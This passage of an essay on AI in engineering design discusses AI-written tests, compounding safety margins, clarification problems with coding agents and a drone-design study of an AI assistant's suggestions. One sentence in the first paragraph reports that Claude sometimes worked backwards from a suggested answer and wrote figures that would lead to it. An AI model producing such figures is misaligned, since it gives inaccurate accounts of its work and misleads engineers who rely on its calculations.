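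They also warn that when an AI writes both a program and its tests, the tests are not independent evidence, because users have to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. The same applies to intermediate results. Claude sometimes worked backwards from a suggested answer and wrote figures that would lead to it, so readers can't rely on a stress figure in the machine's notes until someone recalculates it from the dimensions.

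The middle position reduces performance as well as taking more time. Suppose three parts of a structure pass a load along, and the designer of each part adds 20% to the load received from the one before. The last part must then be designed to carry 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 times the expected load. A search over the whole structure could apply the 20% once and use less material. Interfaces also exclude designs that cross them. The Princeton antennas can meet requirements at their ports, but they would be excluded if engineers had to be able to check each patch of metal separately.

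Agreeing on requirements doesn't help with a requirement nobody thinks of, and agreement is hardest when people don't yet know what they want. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which a coding agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains further, and new misunderstandings appear. Specifying units and interfaces can't settle whether the box should be on the wall at all. At this stage, it would help if a machine questioned the client first, as the engineer did, and it could still size the arm in a way no engineer would.

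### Designers adapt to machines

Engineers' habits change too. Wang and colleagues observe that users now do most of the adapting when they work with coding agents, by learning to phrase requests in ways the agents can handle. In *When faced with increasing complexity*, Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2021) tested how an AI assistant's suggestions affect design work. They randomly assigned students from 18 US universities to design drones with or without the assistant, and analysed 37 who had it and 33 who didn't. Most had little or moderate design experience.

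The students had two 20-minute sessions to meet increasingly difficult objectives. One of the harder ones was to design a drone that could carry 15 pounds for 18 miles at 10 miles an hour and cost no more than $4,000. The assistant suggested drones similar to the student's current design, each improving one property, such as range or cost. It took them from a database that another program had generated.

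Students with the assistant submitted more distinct designs, with more varied layouts and more foils (small wings). They explored more widely, while students without it put more effort into adjusting component sizes. When the researchers mapped all the submitted designs by similarity, the two groups' drones were mostly in different regions.

Song and colleagues conclude that the assistant helped most with moderately complex objectives and less with the most complex. The novelty and exploration results support this, because the differences in both disappeared at the fourth objective. The quality results don't clearly support it, since the difference was 0.66 standard deviations at the third objective and 0.68 at the fourth. Fewer drones met the fourth objective, which is probably why that result missed statistical significance (p = 0.061), and nobody met the fifth.

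Some of the wider exploration may also have come from the assistant, since a student who accepts an unusual suggestion will submit an unusual drone without having searched any differently. The study didn't test whether the students kept designing this way without the assistant. If they did, people could come to design more like machines. That would make a machine's designs easier for engineers to understand, but it could also make engineers less useful as independent reviewers. For example, a designer who has learned from the assistant to add foils may be less likely to ask whether the drone needs them.
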